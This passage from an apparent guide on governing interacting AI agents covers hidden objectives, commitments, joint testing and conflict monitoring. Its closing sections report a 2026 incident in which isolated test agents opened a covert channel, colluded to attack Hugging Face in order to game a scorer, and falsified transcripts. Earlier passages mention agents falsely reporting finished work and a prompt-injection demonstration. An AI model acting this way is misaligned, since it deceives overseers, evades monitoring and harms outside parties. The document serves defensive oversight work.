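The retailer can tell that the two objectives conflict over price without knowing the supplier's true limit. It loses more when the supplier hides how much it cares about other terms. A supplier that is short of cash might take $1 off each toy to be paid in ten days instead of 60, and paying early might cost the retailer only 20 cents per toy. The two could share a gain of 80 cents per toy, but the supplier's agent may keep quiet to avoid looking desperate. The retailer would then miss a point on which the objectives are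 aligned.

Concealment can also be legitimate. Reid and colleagues mention a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift, in which 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns without sharing customer data. An agent may also be less open than its organisation wants. It may falsely claim to have finished a job, or exaggerate its need for a shared resource, even though its principal promised fair dealing. The retailer's inventory agent did something similar within one company when it marked every order "critical".

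One remedy is a verifiable claim, which uses cryptography to prove a single fact without revealing the details behind it. A buyer's agent could prove that it has enough money without showing its bank balance. This works for facts that somebody can check, such as funds, a permission or a certificate, but not for the lowest price a supplier would accept, which the supplier can change at any time, or for whether an agent will do what it agreed to do.

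Binding commitments reduce the need to know another agent's objectives. If the supplier has to forfeit a $5,000 deposit when it delivers late, the retailer can worry less about how highly the supplier's agent ranks punctuality. Reputation systems give weaker protection, because an agent could deliver fifty $100 orders honestly, then take $20,000 for the next one and deliver nothing. Its owner could also return under a new name, or create many false identities that vouch for one another.

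Joint tests, in which several organisations enter their agents into a shared copy of the environment, work well for finding problems that nobody wants, such as the two meanings of "deadline". They work less well for conflicts that one side hopes to win. A supplier has little reason to show a customer how far its agent will drop the price, and it could give the agent it tests different instructions from the one it later deploys. Collusion is even harder to find this way because the sellers profit from it, so the marketplace or a regulator has to look for it.

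Reid and colleagues note that methods for such shared tests are still under development. Without a shared test, an organisation can build imitations of the agents it expects to meet, but the results depend on its guesses about those agents. It should at least test with more than one kind of imitation, for example an honest supplier, a stubborn one and one that lies about its stock.

### What makes a comparison out of date

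An objective can change even in the middle of a deal. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. During the negotiation, which takes several days, the agent's principal corrects the limit to $10,000. But the agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The company can't undo the purchase alone and has to use the marketplace's dispute process. Anyone who read the agent's record when it agreed to the price would have seen the correct limit and wrongly expected the agent to follow it. The agent should have checked the limit again before committing, and a cooling-off period would have given the principal time to cancel.

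Most changes are slower, and they don't all require repeating the whole analysis:

| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version | Tests of every agent that uses the model |
| Edited prompt, metric or limit | The agent's row and column in the matrix, and its tests |
| New tool or permission | The list of who changes and who relies on each shared thing, then any new pairs |
| New agent, or more copies of an old one | The new pairs, and the total demand for each shared resource |
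| Scarcer resource, such as a smaller budget | The total demand for it, and every boundary condition that mentions it |
| New trading partner or new shared rules | The pairs that cross the boundary, with a joint test if possible |

In a group of ten agents, editing one prompt affects nine pairs, or 18 cells. At five minutes a cell, rechecking them takes an hour and a half, which is reasonable for a new objective but too much for a corrected spelling mistake. Somebody therefore has to decide which edits require a recheck.

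Some of these events happen without the deployer's knowledge. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents in the Index relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so one developer's update could change the behaviour of both the retailer's agents and its suppliers' agents in the same week. HubSpot's Breeze, one of the platforms they studied, chooses the model automatically. An agent card has a version number, but the retailer would have to rely on the supplier to change that number whenever the supplier edited a prompt.

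Agents can also gain new connections while they work. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration by the security company Zenity Labs, in which hidden instructions made an agent set up a new chat connection and respond to messages from an attacker's bot. Nobody at the deploying company would have known about the new pair to compare. Repeating the comparison on a fixed schedule as well, perhaps every three months, would help catch changes that nobody reported.

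### Signs of conflict to watch for

Agents adapt to one another, so a conflict can develop even when none of these events has occurred. These signs are worth monitoring:

- One agent repeatedly reverses another's work on the same item within hours or days.
- Requests become smaller, more frequent or more urgent, although business is steady.
- A shared budget or quota runs out earlier each month.
- One agent's tasks increasingly wait for another agent.
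- An agent uses a channel, or contacts another agent, that is not in any record.

Each sign is a reason to investigate, not proof of a conflict. Wikipedia's bots, for example, have a long history of harmlessly reverting each other's edits. The retailer might have a person review any purchase order that two agents change back and forth twice in a day.

The person reviewing the cases also has to notice the conflict. Reid and colleagues suggest inserting known failures among the real cases and measuring how many the reviewers catch. The retailer could hide a few split orders among those sent to the finance director for approval. If the director approves all the planted orders, the lack of reported conflicts is very weak evidence that there are none.

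Across organisations, each participant sees only its own side. Reid and colleagues imagine an energy market in which many households have agents that look for the cheapest supplier. One supplier cuts its price slightly and all the agents switch to it. Demand surges and the supplier raises its price, so the agents all move to the next supplier, which then raises its price too. Each household's agent is behaving sensibly, and only someone who can see all the switching would recognise the cycle. Under federated governance, whoever runs the market can watch for such patterns and slow or pause trading, but no one has that responsibility in an open environment.

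### When the expected interactions are wrong from the start

A check only for conflict between agents would have missed what happened at OpenAI in July 2026, because the agents cooperated. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large number of agents, which it intended to keep isolated from one another. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later reported that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through an internal service that they used to install software (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

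Each of these agents had its own task, so their objectives were neutral as written. A comparison matrix would have contained only zeros, and a list of expected interactions would have been empty.

But some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents assigned them came to share the unrecorded aim of tricking the automated scorer into passing them. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers, which Anderson had described as the goal. Some agents put their own tasks at risk by running experiments to get information for the group, so the instruction to complete a task was a poor guide to what they would do.

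A list of what the agents shared would have been more useful than a list of expected interactions, because it could have included the installation service. Somebody would still have had to realise that agents could use the service to leave messages. Asking what an agent would do if its task were impossible might also have helped. A written limit might not have been enough, since METR found agents that recognised the attack as outside their task and joined anyway.

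The incident also shows how hard such cooperation is to catch. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours of the first message, and the attack began three days later, so a weekly review could have come too late. Only a small share of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched took part. If that share was 5%, a reviewer who read 20 random transcripts would have had a 36% chance of missing every agent involved. The agents also looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Monitoring should therefore rely on logs that the agents cannot alter. Closing the channel once may not be enough. Anderson reports that OpenAI cleared the original message board without detecting it, and that the agents eventually set it up again.

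The tests took place under unusual conditions. Anderson notes that OpenAI had deliberately turned off monitoring systems and used models less inclined to refuse hacking tasks. METR's figures are approximate. Its team spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, though it calls these agents often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR says that, apart from the redactions the account points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

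Reid and colleagues write that an organisation enters federated or open environments by choosing to operate there. OpenAI governed every agent in its test and had not chosen to operate in such an environment, yet the agents attacked a company that had not agreed to be involved. The 2026 report does consider that agents may leave their intended environment, and recommends that testers play the part of the agent and try to get out. When agents are supposed to work in isolation, it recommends that testers also try to leave a message where another agent would find it.
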